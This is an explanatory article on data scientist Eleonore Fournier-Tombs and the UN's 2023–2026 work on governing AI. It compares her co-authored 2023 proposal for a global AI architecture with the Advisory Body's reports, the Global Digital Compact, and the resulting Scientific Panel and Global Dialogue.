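# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs on the UN Advisory Body on AI and the Global Digital Compact

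## Who Fournier-Tombs is and how the UN process on AI worked

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs is a data scientist who researched AI policy at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a think tank inside the UN system. In 2023 and 2024 she was also Research Lead for the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts who advised the UN on how countries might govern AI together. Their work contributed to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024, and later to a new UN scientific panel and a new UN policy forum. In January 2026 New York State named her its Chief AI Officer (Quinlan, 2026, *New York State replaces AI chief, names new chief digital officer*).

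Fournier-Tombs's view is worth studying mainly because she co-wrote a proposal for global AI governance before the Advisory Body met, so readers can compare what she asked for with what the UN produced. She then coordinated research for the people who wrote the UN's own proposal, and in 2025 she published advice for the scientific panel that resulted from that proposal.

Fournier-Tombs's background is in data work more than in law or diplomacy. She managed human development data for the UN's Human Development Report Office from 2012 to 2015, according to her UNU-CPR staff profile, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*. For her doctorate at the University of Geneva, she built a machine learning method to measure the quality of online political deliberation, and at McGill University she applied it to parliamentary debates in Nunavut, Yukon and the Northwest Territories. She then worked for the UN's humanitarian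 office and the World Bank, where her projects included modelling COVID-19 in countries already in crisis. In 2021 she founded a research lab on accountable AI at the University of Ottawa. At UNU-CPR she headed the Anticipatory Action and Innovation programme, which started in 2023.

### The Advisory Body and her place in it

In UN practice, an advisory body is a group of people whom the Secretary-General asks for advice. Governments do not have to follow that advice, or even reply to it. António Guterres, the Secretary-General at the time, chose this body's members from more than 2,000 nominations, which came from governments and a public call. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* lists a final total of 39 members from 33 countries. Some announcements give 38 because the terms of reference provide for 38 members plus a "member Secretary".

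The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their employers to anything. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes its text as a "majority consensus" and states that no member had to endorse every point. A small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy supported the members. The money came from outside the regular UN budget, from eleven governments, the European Union, the international organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund.

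Fournier-Tombs supported the body's members. When UNU-CPR announced her appointment, it described the job as coordinating research for them on AI risks, opportunities and governance solutions, through both the interim and the final report. She is not among the 39 members listed in the final report. The recommendations are the members' own, so a sentence in either report is not evidence of her opinion, even where it agrees with something she wrote elsewhere.

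In a brief statement on taking the job, she spoke of both the "potential risks and pitfalls of AI" and "immense opportunities for sustainable development", and hoped for "more nuanced and impactful solutions". This language is typical of an appointment notice and gives little indication of which institutions she wanted.

UN documents use the abbreviation HLAB for both the Advisory Body on AI and the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism. The Board looked at the whole system of international cooperation and reported in 2023, before the Advisory Body on AI existed. Fournier-Tombs has a link to both groups. When UNU-CPR hired her, it noted that her new programme had already provided input to the Board's work.

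### What states adopted, and why it does not bind them

After the Advisory Body finished its work, member states continued the process through the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. Under the UN Charter, an Assembly resolution on a subject like AI is a recommendation to governments and is binding mainly within the UN itself. The Assembly can create a new UN body, write its terms of reference and decide who sits on it, and these decisions take effect as soon as the resolution passes. But a resolution cannot require a government to regulate an AI company or the company to hand over information.

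A summit pact is a declaration that governments negotiate for a special meeting of their leaders. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in New York, covers far more than technology. It is another General Assembly resolution, numbered A/RES/79/1 according to the Global Governance Institute's *UN Summit of the Future and Development* (2024). The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact. A compact is a set of shared political commitments that states negotiate and adopt but do not ratify. Two ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, led the talks on the Compact as co-facilitators. Eneström said the process took 18 months.

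Each government consents to a treaty separately, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and then owes the other parties compliance under international law. Nuclear safeguards are the strongest case that the Advisory Body's members discussed in their final report. They counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and monitors nuclear activity, backed by the threat of Security Council action. Nothing in the AI process has this structure. A government that ignores the Compact breaks a political promise rather than a treaty, and other governments may complain about it at a review meeting.

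This weakness matters for judging Fournier-Tombs's hopes for the UN. It is not unique to AI, and the Advisory Body and its research staff could not have removed it by writing better recommendations, because only states can make a treaty.

States created two institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members and assesses existing evidence about AI every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a meeting where governments discuss policy, with companies, academics and civil society present.

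The usual model for the Scientific Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists review published climate research for governments rather than conduct new research. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so negotiators can start from an agreed account of the science.

### The sequence from 2023 to 2026

- 26 October 2023: Guterres convened the Advisory Body for 12 months.
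- 21 December 2023: its members launched their interim report, with a press release from the United Nations, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023).
- 19 September 2024: they published the final report, a date that Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) confirms.
- 22 September 2024: member states adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact annexed to it.
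- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*. The resolution is number 79/325.
- 1 July 2026: the Scientific Panel released its first assessment, as Finlay (2026) noted in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.
- 6 July 2026: the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva for two days, according to UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

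The Advisory Body's 39 members produced their interim report in eight weeks, then consulted more than 2,000 people over five months and wrote the final report in less than three months. This schedule suggests that the members, most of whom presumably had other jobs, relied on whoever gathered and sorted the evidence. That is a reason to think that the Research Lead saw the work up close.

Governments adopted the Compact three days after the final report came out, but the two texts had been developed in parallel. On the day of the report's release, Eneström told an audience at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in New York that the Compact's proposal for a scientific panel built "very much" on the Advisory Body's work, and that she and Milambo had been in contact with its members throughout.

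The Compact contained the idea of a panel, but the Assembly took another eleven months to settle what the panel would be. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), an article for The Global Observatory, Fournier-Tombs wrote that Costa Rica and Spain led an "arduous process" of negotiation over the terms of reference, made harder by the high stakes and the differing positions of member states.

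### Her public record and its limits

Five items bear most directly on Fournier-Tombs's views on the UN's governance of AI, and she is the sole named author of only one.

The earliest is *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a technical note that Fournier-Tombs wrote with Muznah Siddiqui, Céline Castets-Renard and Valère Ndior. It dates from September 2023, a month after Guterres announced the Advisory Body and a month before it met, and proposes what a global system might contain. Because the note has four authors, the safest reading is that she was willing to sign every proposal in it, though some may not have been hers.

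The second item is the Carnegie Council event of 19 September 2024, which Fournier-Tombs moderated. The Council published a full transcript, *Unlocking Cooperation*. The panellists were Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the UN's telecommunication agency; Vilas Dhar, a member of the Advisory Body; and the two co-facilitators. Fournier-Tombs mostly asked questions, and the answers are the panellists' views, not hers. She also made a few remarks of her own, including that she "wholeheartedly" agreed that a broader group of people building AI would produce tools better suited to the UN's development goals.

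The Global Observatory article of September 2025 is the only piece she signed alone, though it credits five people for research support. It is the best source for her own judgement, but most of it is about how the Scientific Panel should assess risk, and only about a paragraph covers the negotiations. In December 2025, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and two colleagues (2025) published a brief on how scientific panels can inform international cooperation.

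The last item is an episode of UNU-CPR's podcast, *Multilateralism UNpacked*, from the time of her move to New York. UNU-CPR's programme notes give the questions, including what role the UN "can realistically play in global AI governance", but not her replies. They are therefore evidence only of what she discussed.

She has also spoken and written a good deal about diplomats' use of AI. She wrote an article on AI agents in political deliberations in November 2024, and in April 2026 she moderated a Carnegie Council discussion on the same theme, *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026). This work follows from her doctorate, but whether a delegation should let software draft its positions is a separate question from how the UN should govern AI.

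Fournier-Tombs appears to have published no review of either Advisory Body report. The United Nations University catalogue lists eight publications under her name for 2023 and 2024, on topics from disinformation to synthetic data, and none assesses the reports. Two outsiders published assessments soon after the reports came out. The law professor David Kaye evaluated the interim report within two months of its release, in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa published a critique a week after the final report, with a title that begins *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises* (2024).

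As an insider, Fournier-Tombs explains well in her 2025 article what outsiders tend to get wrong, such as which step depended on which, who did the negotiating, and how much work lay behind a short clause. The article is also mild where one would expect it to be. She calls the creation of the Scientific Panel a "milestone" and mentions the "diverging perspectives" of member states, but she does not name a state that objected or a proposal that was dropped as a result. She was then employed by the UN's university and writing about a process she had helped to staff, and the Scientific Panel had not yet produced a report that anyone could criticise.

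The Carnegie Council event included a small example of the same thing. Francesco Lapenta, an academic in the audience, asked the speakers what one element should have been in the text but was left out. Fournier-Tombs called it a good question, took two more from the floor, and handed all three to the panel. Milambo conceded that the level of ambition had come down a bit. Eneström thought they had kept the ambition up but said they had to give up some concrete, measurable commitments. Dhar said he would step outside his "UN hat" to answer, then admitted he was still moderating himself a little. Fournier-Tombs's silence doesn't show much, since a moderator is supposed to leave the answers to others and the Compact was still three days from adoption. But if Dhar, a member of the Advisory Body, felt he had to set aside his UN role to speak freely, Fournier-Tombs, who was on its research staff,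 probably had at least as much reason to be careful.

The 2023 technical note is therefore better evidence of what Fournier-Tombs wanted from the UN than anything she said in 2024, even though she wrote it with three co-authors. They wrote it before the Advisory Body had met, when she had no agreed text to defend.

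## What she proposed before the Advisory Body met

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wrote *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* mainly for the incoming members of the Advisory Body. The note makes a case for UN leadership, examines which parts of existing international bodies might suit AI, and sets out four decisions for the members to make. They published it on 16 October, according to the United Nations University's catalogue, only ten days before the Advisory Body convened.

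The idea of a "global architecture" came from the Board on Effective Multilateralism, which used the term for a set of definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks. UNU-CPR held a workshop with over 30 academics and UN officials in July 2023 to develop the idea. More than half of the 32 people whom Fournier-Tombs and her colleagues thanked worked for the UN or its agencies, including Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Four came from groups concerned with women or feminism in AI, and none came from a company that develops leading AI models. Such a group was likely to favour a large role for the UN, so the argument matters more than the number of people who supported it.

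### The case for UN leadership

Fournier-Tombs and three colleagues began with the risks of AI, which range from unintended ones, such as bias that repeats past discrimination in new systems, to deliberate ones, including surveillance, autonomous weapons, deepfakes and digital violence against women. The four concluded that states cannot regulate AI independently, because these harms cross borders.

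They then argued that AI affects work the UN already does:

- **Development.** They cited an estimate that AI could help with 134 of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's goals for 2030, and hold back 51.
- **Human rights.** No universal agreement covers automated decisions or personal data, but existing human rights treaties apply to AI as they do to anything else.
- **Peace.** In 2022 a lethal attack hit the UN peacekeeping operation in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and some of the blame fell on online disinformation.

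National governments wrote the first AI rules, and regional and international organisations followed. The last part of the argument is that, without the UN to coordinate them, some rules would duplicate each other and some problems would have no rules at all. Companies and civil society groups would face different standards in different places.

Ndior (2023), a co-author of the note, gave a fuller account of this problem in his own paper, *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture*. He identified four causes of fragmentation. Institutions define AI differently. Some regulate things that use AI, such as facial recognition or autonomous vehicles, rather than AI itself. Some want a safety framework, while others want guarantees for users or formal compliance. Their goals range from encouraging good practice to banning certain uses. The note's passages on regional organisations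 and human rights follow Ndior's paper closely, so those arguments probably originated with him.

The argument about the UN's own use of AI is more clearly Fournier-Tombs's. Two years earlier, writing alone, she had pointed out that national and regional AI laws do not apply to the UN, in *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI* (The Next Web, 2021). She noted that the UN refugee agency had developed a biometric database covering 7.1 million refugees. She wanted a system like the one the European Commission had just proposed, in which developers of high-risk AI need authorisation before they release it. Ethical frameworks without legal backing, she wrote, are "merely best practices with no means of enforcement". The article is good evidence that she personally favoured binding rules, at least for the UN itself. The 2023 note is milder on this subject and recommends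 only more detail on the ethical principles that UN agencies published in 2022.

### Kerry's case for networks

Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the most direct argument against UN leadership. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) responded to a leaked draft of the Advisory Body's final report rather than the 2023 note, but both documents share the premise that AI needs global governance with the UN at the centre.

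Kerry agreed that AI needs international cooperation but denied that this requires global governance. By mid-2024 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had agreed a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, and 53 countries had endorsed it. Several governments had set up institutes to test new models. Kerry thought these overlapping arrangements were a strength, since small groups can move quickly and one can carry on if another stalls. He expected a body of 193 states with very different interests to be slower and to sharpen geopolitical divisions. He also doubted the comparison with climate science, because only a small group of experts has access to most of the relevant data on AI. He thought the UN should help poorer countries get access to AI and the skills to use it, rather than place a "superstructure" over everything else.

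Others had reached similar conclusions. In *Global AI Governance and the UN*, Nabil (2023) expected a single global regulator to struggle with its members' competing priorities and political values, and preferred separate initiatives within existing UN agencies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex", in which several institutions each do part of the job.

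Kerry agrees with the 2023 note's point about cross-border risk, so it does not rebut his argument. Such risk is a reason for governments to work together, but the G7 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) might be an adequate forum.

The claim about gaps by Fournier-Tombs and colleagues could answer Kerry, who asked which functions in managing AI risk nobody was already performing, but they did not name one themselves. They cited a paper that did, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It listed eight functions that international bodies might perform, from safety research to controlling access to chips. It found early efforts to set standards, but little help with putting them into practice and little oversight or certification. This is the kind of gap Kerry was asking about, although the new testing institutes had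 begun to fill part of it by the time he wrote.

The note's best reply is about who takes part. According to the leaked draft, 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI agreements outside the UN. Kerry replied that many countries participate indirectly, for example when African Union leaders attend G7 summits. But summit guests have much less power over the text than members do. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues warned that regional organisations, particularly in the Global South, may oppose rules that ignore their concerns, and Kerry's networks give them no vote.

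One problem with universal membership is that the most important member may refuse to cooperate. The United States and Paraguay voted against the Scientific Panel in the General Assembly, according to *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI* (2026). The UN can proceed without American support, but the United States dominates AI development.

The arguments about peacekeeping and the UN's own software are sound but narrow. No G7 code covers how a UN agency should handle refugees' fingerprints. Kerry would probably not object to UN rules here, since he accepted that an AI office in the UN Secretariat might help to align UN bodies. The two sides also agree about capacity-building. The note therefore makes a good case that the UN should govern its own AI, give excluded countries a vote and help them build expertise, but a weaker case that it should lead on safety rules for everyone else.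 Sceptics disagree about where to draw this line. Kerry objected to a UN body that would evaluate technical standards, while *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* suggests that the UN may have an advantage in technical standards and ethics.

### Norms and building blocks

Fournier-Tombs and her colleagues wanted a global system to cover ethical, legal and technical norms. Ethical norms are society's expectations of AI. The main example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in 2021. Legal norms attach consequences to violations, and in 2023 only a handful of countries were developing them. Technical norms are engineering standards from groups such as the International Organization for Standardization. They suit problems with a technical fix, such as training data that lacks variety. Fournier-Tombs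 and her colleagues saw ethical work as the groundwork for legal and technical norms.

The institutions they looked at were the IPCC, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. They broke these bodies into 13 parts and described how each part might work for AI. The most important are below.

| Building block | What it would do for AI |
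|---|---|
| Convention | A binding treaty that sets out principles, objectives and rules of governance, starting from UNESCO's recommendation |
| Standards and protocols | More detailed rules under the convention, on subjects such as hardware, labour or open-source technology |
| Assessments | Scientific reviews of the state of AI, and of global and national progress |
| Capacity development | Help for governments with hardware, software, connectivity and skills |
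| Technical commission | Regular expert meetings, which could divide by topic |
| Governing council | Approves the technical commission's recommendations; the aviation and atomic energy councils have 36 and 35 members |
| Assembly | All member states, meeting every one to three years to vote on some decisions and elect the council |
| Regional commissions | Lead on putting the convention and protocols into practice in each region |
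| Human rights coordination | Advises, monitors and possibly receives complaints |

The remaining parts are a secretariat, research scientists to write the assessments, a list of invited outside organisations, and a way to coordinate with UN agencies in fields such as health. Two UN agencies might share the secretariat, as they do for the IPCC.

The proposal did not trace a risk through these parts, but its descriptions of them imply a rough order. One such risk is facial recognition that fails for women who wear a hijab, a problem that *Gender-sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia* (Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had raised about surveillance cameras in Malaysian cities. Several governments might begin to use such a system to check people's identity before paying benefits.

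1. Women who lose their payments complain to the human rights mechanism. A regional commission reports similar cases in neighbouring countries.
2. Research scientists study how often the systems fail, and for whom, and publish the results in the next assessment.
3. A working group of the technical commission drafts a standard, perhaps one that requires developers to test error rates for different groups. Companies and women's organisations comment on the draft.
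4. The governing council approves the standard. If it needs a new protocol, the assembly may have to vote, which could mean a wait of up to three years.
5. The regional commissions work with governments to apply the standard. Capacity development staff train local testers, and the coordination mechanism takes the standard to UN agencies that use biometrics to deliver aid.
6. A later assessment shows whether the failures have become less common.

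This system would be fairly good at noticing the problem and agreeing on a response, but less good at making anyone comply. A company could decline to share its error rates, and a government outside the convention could ignore the standard. The atomic energy agency is one of the note's three models, but the building blocks don't include inspection, the agency's best-known feature. Ho and colleagues did include compliance monitoring in their list of functions.

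Ndior wrote that an enforcement mechanism is very likely to guarantee that AI is regulated, but is also the option most likely to provoke resistance and deter states from joining. He considered periodic reporting by states and companies more likely to win agreement.

In the note, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues also wrote that they did not mean to imply that a new UN organisation was the only way forward. They presented the building blocks as tools to choose from. Existing agencies could supply several of them, but a convention with its own assembly and elected council would closely resemble a new organisation. In his own paper, Ndior preferred a forum, the Global Commission that the Board on Effective Multilateralism had proposed for digital issues in general, partly because it would not need a founding charter. The joint note lists the advantages of such a commission, including room to deal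 with later technologies such as quantum computing, but does not choose it over the alternatives, so it is unclear whether Fournier-Tombs shared Ndior's preference.

### Four decisions for the Advisory Body

**Agile policymaking.** Fournier-Tombs and colleagues rejected the common assumption that rules for a fast-changing technology have to be broad and non-binding. They borrowed the word "agile" from software development, where teams release code in short cycles and revise it often. The convention would be binding and change slowly, while working groups would meet regularly to update the standards under it. They thought scientific assessments should appear at least once a year, because the IPCC's cycle of six or seven years is far too slow for AI.

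This is a reasonable answer to Kerry's worry about speed, but it would be a big commitment for governments. A state that joined would be accepting standards that nobody had written yet. The authors also suggested "possibly moving beyond consensus-based models", which could bind a state to rules it had voted against. The experts might still fall behind, and Ho and colleagues listed the pace of AI progress among the main obstacles to any international standard-setter.

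The note proposes that companies participate without a vote because, unlike governments, they do not answer to citizens. Outside organisations could apply to join a list, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then attend meetings as contributors instead of observers. The UN could also hold special consultations and coordinate with existing groups such as the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and charities. Civil society would participate on the same terms, with quotas for characteristics including location, age, race, gender, socioeconomic status and disability.

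Denying companies a vote protects the system's legitimacy but doesn't give it the information they hold. Ndior suggested regular reports from industry. He also proposed public notice before new rules, so that anyone could comment, and dedicated consultations with the communities that AI affects most.

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wanted the UN's regional commissions, such as the Economic Commission for Africa, to pass global standards down to countries and pass countries' ideas back up. Within the UN, they suggested a coordinating body like the one for humanitarian aid, in which each agency has a defined role. They also wanted links with initiatives outside the UN. The note comes closest to Kerry here, since the UN would connect existing efforts more than replace them. It has no rule for deciding which should prevail when a global standard conflicts with a regional law.

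Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors left open how far a global system should cover military AI. Some people wanted it to cover only civilian uses, because separate disarmament talks were already dealing with autonomous weapons. Many others thought leaving out arms control would be a mistake, given its effects on human rights and peace. The paper suggested separate but overlapping bodies as a compromise. A purely civilian system would be hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument, which relies heavily on threats to peace, but military powers would probably be less willing to join a system that covered their weapons.

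The other question of scope is which civilian uses to regulate. The European Commission's 2021 draft law banned a few uses of AI, imposed strict rules on eight high-risk areas such as policing and employment, and left low-risk systems mostly alone. Feminist and other civil society organisations objected that risk varies between groups, so a use that is high-risk for most people may be unacceptable for a marginalised group. The note reports this criticism without adopting group-specific risk levels, but it recommends that any future body consider how different populations experience a risk when defining "high-risk".

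As a hypothetical example, suppose an identity check wrongly rejects 10% of women who cover their hair but only 0.5% of other applicants. If these women are 5% of all applicants, the overall error rate is just under 1%. A regulator might accept that rate even though the system doesn't work for one in ten of these women.

Fournier-Tombs had worked on this problem before the note, in the January 2023 report on Southeast Asia. She and her colleagues divided the gender risks of AI into discrimination, stereotyping and exclusion, which includes the shortage of women among AI developers. The report covered Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines and drew on 23 interviews, so it is more useful for identifying questions than for measuring how common the harms are. Its first recommendation was a committee or task force that would begin by revisiting the EU's list of high-risk uses and adding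 any that local conditions required. This responds to the feminist objection, but it also works against the third decision point, since a company could face a different list in each country. A global minimum list with local additions would be one way to reconcile the two.

Cupać (2025) argued in *The Gender Code* that risk-based rules tend to target separate, measurable harms and can miss a pattern that isn't visible in any single decision, such as a recommendation system that consistently shows fewer women as professionals. Changing the risk level for one group would not fix that. The Southeast Asia report's category of exclusion comes closer to addressing this problem, because it concerns women's place in the whole system.

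The note's practical example of inclusion is modest. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues praised Connected Women, a social enterprise in the Philippines that trains women to label data for AI. By the organisation's own figures, it had awarded 1,046 scholarships since 2020, but only 20% of graduates found work immediately.

In March 2024, digital rights expert Marwa Azelmat said in *How can the UN's new advisory body on AI help drive gender equality?* (Donback, 2024) that she wanted the Advisory Body to have a working group devoted entirely to gender, because gender tends to slip "between the lines" when it is only a cross-cutting theme. The same complaint could be made of the 2023 note, which mentions gender in the quotas, the training example and the discussion of risk levels, but gives none of the 13 building blocks specific responsibility for it.

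## What the two reports and the Global Digital Compact kept

Governments took up two main parts of the system Fournier-Tombs and her colleagues sketched in 2023: a regular scientific assessment and a meeting open to all states. They left out the convention, the standards under it and the elected council that would have approved those standards. The Advisory Body itself did some of this narrowing. It listed binding norms as a possible function in December 2023, but none of its September 2024 recommendations would have bound a state.

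The comparison here is original to this reference, and both reports are the work of the Advisory Body's members, not Fournier-Tombs. An idea that appears in both the 2023 note and the final report may have reached the members through her, through the people they consulted, or because many others were proposing it at the time.

### The interim report's seven functions

In the interim report, the members set out five principles for governing AI and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The United Nations press release called the functions the report's "central piece". The members arranged them by "institutional hardness", a term that Kaye noted they never defined, though it seems to mean a progression from advice to enforcement:

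1. Assess the state of AI regularly, roughly as the IPCC does for the climate.
2. Make different countries' rules compatible, or "interoperable".
3. Harmonise technical standards and ways of managing risk.
4. Help people to use AI, particularly in the Global South.
5. Promote cooperation across borders, including the sharing of expertise and resources.
6. Monitor risks and coordinate the response to emergencies.
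7. Hold developers and users to account through binding norms and enforcement.

The seventh function is the closest the members came to the 2023 note's convention, but it was only an option, because they did not say at that point which functions they would recommend. The sixth function went beyond the note, since none of the note's 13 building blocks deals with emergencies.

Kaye liked the members' diagnosis that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI while its harms fall unevenly on everyone else. His main objection was that the remedies did not follow from it. The members emphasized interoperability, but he could not see how this would reduce anyone's power. A country with its own approach to data protection has no obvious reason to fit its rules to another country's, and multinational companies would be the clearest beneficiaries. He was puzzled that the members had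 not considered competition law.

Kaye also thought the principles were too vague to settle real disputes. The one on data called for rules that protect privacy while "actively facilitating the use of such data", and he asked what a regulator should do when it has to choose between the two. He pointed out that the members never mentioned the UN human rights office and paid little attention to AI's use of energy. He wanted civil society groups and technical experts to be accredited participants who could chair the new bodies, whereas the 2023 note offered them only a chance to contribute without a vote.

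The members dealt with some of this in the final report. They explained that without interoperability, countries might compete for business by weakening their rules. They named the human rights office as a possible partner and a source of staff, but did not give it the central role Kaye had in mind. They wrote one sentence on competition law, leaving it to national and regional authorities, and suggested that the UN could help local start-ups get training data from abroad. They still did not choose between privacy and the use of data. Their proposed data framework would create no new rights and would not prescribe how existing ones apply. Kaye's objections about market power and data therefore apply to the final report almost as well as to the interim one.

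### The final report's seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI replaced the seven functions with seven recommendations, most of them for a new body or network:

1. A scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks emerge.
2. A policy dialogue, twice a year, where governments and others would compare their approaches and could report serious AI incidents voluntarily.
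3. A standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. The members counted 117 AI standards from the main standards bodies by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, with no agreed definition of terms such as "fairness" and "safety".
4. A capacity development network of training centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region, that would share trainers, computing power and data.
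5. A global fund for countries that cannot afford these things themselves. Of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models, none was in a developing country.
6. A data framework with common principles for AI training data and model contracts for sharing it.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, had "closely supported" the members throughout but was disappointed by the result, which it compared to a "plug-in". In its view, the members had abandoned the interim report's premise that form follows function, that is, deciding what global governance needs to do before designing institutions to do it. Instead, they had looked for gaps between existing initiatives and proposed something to fill each one.

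The final report largely bears this out. The members organised their proposals around gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. In a box near the end, they restated the old premise and advised readers to think about functions rather than about which existing institution AI most resembles, but they did not derive the seven recommendations that way. They explained that they had considered the UN's shortcomings and what it could realistically achieve within a year.

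Global Partners Digital also regretted that the members gave less attention to agreeing common norms, the subject of the second and third functions. That criticism is fair, because the standards exchange would have listed and debated standards that other organisations write, and the policy dialogue would have shared good practice. Global Partners Digital's other complaint, that monitoring risks and harmonising standards should come before wider access to AI, is harder to assess. The members suggested risk thresholds as an early priority for the dialogue, but they also wanted the fund to pay for its first projects within six months.

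It also raised the concern that a single office, probably in New York, would be harder for outside groups to influence than the UN's scattered forums. The members had partly anticipated this by proposing a joint steering committee and staff on loan from other agencies. Those measures would spread influence among UN agencies but do less to help a small charity be heard.

The 2023 note and the final report both use the word "agile", but with nearly opposite meanings. In the note, it means regularly revising the standards under a binding convention. The Advisory Body's members use it in the final report to describe an office that would be small and quick to set up, with no power over governments or companies.

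### An agency with enforcement powers

The Advisory Body's terms of reference required its members to consider a new international agency for AI, but they decided not to recommend one. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

They also explained why older regulatory models fit AI badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with specific materials, many of them under state control, and with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons are likely to be cheap and easy to hide. Aviation regulators can easily tell civilian aircraft from military ones, but the same general-purpose AI model can have both civilian and military uses.

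This decision applied to 2024, and the members wrote that states might need such an agency later if the risks become more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers were the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of the time. The agency might then set safety norms, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. On paper, it would be stronger than anything in the 2023 note, which did not propose inspectors.

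The weak point is the timing. The members warned that, because AI is fast and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. Yet they more or less recommended waiting while the scientific panel and the policy dialogue keep watch. They did not define the triggers in measurable terms, and they left any decision to member states.

### What governments put in the Compact

The fifth and last objective of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is about AI. In it, governments promised to assess where AI is heading, make their rules more compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. The first three promises resemble the softer functions in the interim report. Nothing in the AI section corresponds to emergency response or binding norms.

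Only two of the seven recommendations, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, became commitments to create something. In response to the other five, governments called on standards organisations to work together, without proposing a standards exchange. They encouraged partnerships on capacity-building and said they would use existing mechanisms. They asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance in general, not only on data for training AI. They also asked the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital coordination, which would absorb the technology envoy's office and cover much more than AI.

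Governments did not agree to the global fund that the Advisory Body recommended. They instead asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that would "take into account" the recommendation. This is the only place where the Compact's AI section names the Advisory Body.

The table sets the main parts of the 2023 note beside their nearest counterparts.

| 2023 note | Interim report | Final report | Compact |
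|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Binding norms, as a possible function | None | None |
| Standards and protocols, drafted by a technical commission | Harmonised standards | Standards exchange, to list and debate standards | A call for standards bodies to collaborate |
| Assessments by research scientists | Regular assessment of AI | Scientific panel | Scientific Panel |
| Capacity development | Help with using AI; shared expertise and resources | Capacity network and global fund | Partnerships and a request for financing options |
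| Secretariat and coordination of UN agencies | None | AI office | A request to propose a digital office |
| Assembly of all member states | None | Policy dialogue, for discussion only | Global Dialogue, for discussion only |
| Elected governing council | None | None | None |
| Invited organisations | A principle of multi-stakeholder collaboration | A part in the policy dialogue | A part in the Global Dialogue |
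| Regional commissions | None | Regional training centres, which would not apply rules | Recognition of the existing commissions' digital work |
| Human rights coordination | A principle on international law | Human rights office as a possible partner | An existing advice service, on request |

The interim report has few counterparts for the note's institutions because the members were describing tasks rather than institutions at that stage. In the other two columns, bodies for studying and discussing AI survived, but bodies for making and applying rules did not. The reports also contain proposals that the 2023 note lacked, notably a fund, a framework for training data and a way to share incident reports.

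The assessments are the closest match. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wanted them at least once a year, and the Scientific Panel reports annually. This is weak evidence of their influence, though, because they acknowledged in the note that others had already suggested assessments like the IPCC's.

### The event of 19 September 2024

Fournier-Tombs moderated the Carnegie Council event, which UNU-CPR co-organised, and her remarks were short and mostly about inclusion. She said AI had become a mainstream concern only in the previous two years, and that people hoped it would help with problems such as climate change without making inequality worse. She named "optimism and inclusivity" as the theme of the day and gave translation software as an example of how AI might reach people left out of global debates.

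Fournier-Tombs came closest to endorsing the final report when she introduced Vilas Dhar, one of its authors, and said its recommendations "should be and need to be considered by global policymakers". She did not say which of the seven recommendations she would adopt, or whether she wished the report had included anything from her own proposal of a year earlier.

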